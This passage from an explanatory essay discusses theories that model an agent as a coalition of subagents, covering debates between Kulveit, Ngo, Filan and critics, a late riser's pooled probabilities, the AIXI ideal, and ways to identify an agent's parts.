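Filan isn't sure that this captures the difference between beliefs and desires. Beliefs should change to fit the world, whereas people act on desires to change the world. If someone predicts that he will see a cup in his hand, he shouldn't be able to satisfy the prediction by looking at a photograph of one. Kulveit replies that the brain can start from the prediction that the hand is holding the cup and work out what the muscles must be doing. That explains how a prediction could guide an action, but not which predictions behave like goals. The distributions in Lee and colleagues' theory don't include this information.

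The difference affects their results. Suppose one part of the late riser expects him to run on 10 per cent of mornings but wants him to run on all of them. Another expects him to run on 90 per cent but wants him to sleep. If they pool their probabilities, he runs on half of all mornings. Both parts gain, even though there are only two outcomes, because each gets what it wants more often than it expected. Lee and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for agents whose utilities are independent of their probabilities.

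### Doubts about the parts

Some critics think these theories start from a false picture of the mind. One objected to Kulveit that the idea of a mind made of agents has appealed more to computer scientists than to neuroscientists. This critic thinks that a brain has components with different abilities and tendencies, but that calling them agents is of little use, and that the same will be true of the first AI systems that match people.

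Kulveit expects such systems to be composite, much as a human mind is. He adds that a mathematical theory could specify how a system's values may change, and that a description in ordinary words might be less reliable. For example, if we trained a system to be "kind" by its own understanding of the word, that understanding might shift during training. This is a good reason to want a theory of changing values, but it doesn't show that the values belong to subagents.

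Another critic defends the ideal of a unitary agent. *AIXI* is a mathematical description of a perfect learner. It considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it exactly, but a rough approximation learns various simple games without any subagents. The critic argues that parts are useful only if they help the whole form beliefs and pursue its goals, and that an efficient agent will turn them into mere machinery. The Portuguese man o' war, for example, is a colony of small organisms that do different jobs, but they work together so closely that people mistake it for a jellyfish.

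Ngo agrees that the two descriptions converge for an agent that plans almost perfectly. The chess program Stockfish can ignore ordinary chess wisdom because it calculates so many lines of play. An agent that plans less well in the real world may need parts that think in different terms. One part might propose an elaborate business plan that another part doesn't understand well enough to criticise, but the second part could still object that such plans usually fail. An agent that forced both parts to use the same concepts might lose that warning.

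The critic also asks where the division ends, since agents can't consist of smaller agents forever. Ngo says it ends with parts whose tasks are so simple that they hardly need to plan. A part that controls picking up a cup might get a utility of 1 if it succeeds within a second, 0 if it doesn't and −10 if it knocks the cup over. He is willing to call such parts utility maximisers.

This dispute is hard to settle because Ngo's theory doesn't yet make exact predictions. He insists that coalitions are more than a way to build something that approximates AIXI, but to show this he would need a case where the two behave differently. The critic has since become less confident that a theory based on AIXI's kind of learning is complete, but still isn't convinced that coalitions are the right replacement.

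A further difficulty is that we can choose the parts to suit ourselves. Lee and colleagues prove that any agent that gives every outcome some probability can be divided exactly into any number of different parts. For two parts with equal weights, we can choose one distribution Q freely, and the other is

P² / Q

rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1. The man who runs on 62 per cent of mornings may therefore have parts that would run on 80 and 40 per cent of mornings. But he may equally have parts that would run on 99.6 per cent and 1 per cent.

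One option is to accept only divisions in which every part gains. This test rules out every division of this man into two different parts, because he has only two outcomes to choose from. With more outcomes, some divisions would pass. But the welfare gaps change smoothly as we adjust the parts, so wherever one division passes, many slightly different ones do too.

A better way to choose is to interfere with one part and see what happens, as researchers did when they made a simulated mouse ignore its cheese. If a drug switched off only the late riser's desire to sleep, he should run on 80 per cent of mornings if his parts were 80 and 40 per cent, but hardly ever miss a run if they were 99.6 and 1 per cent.
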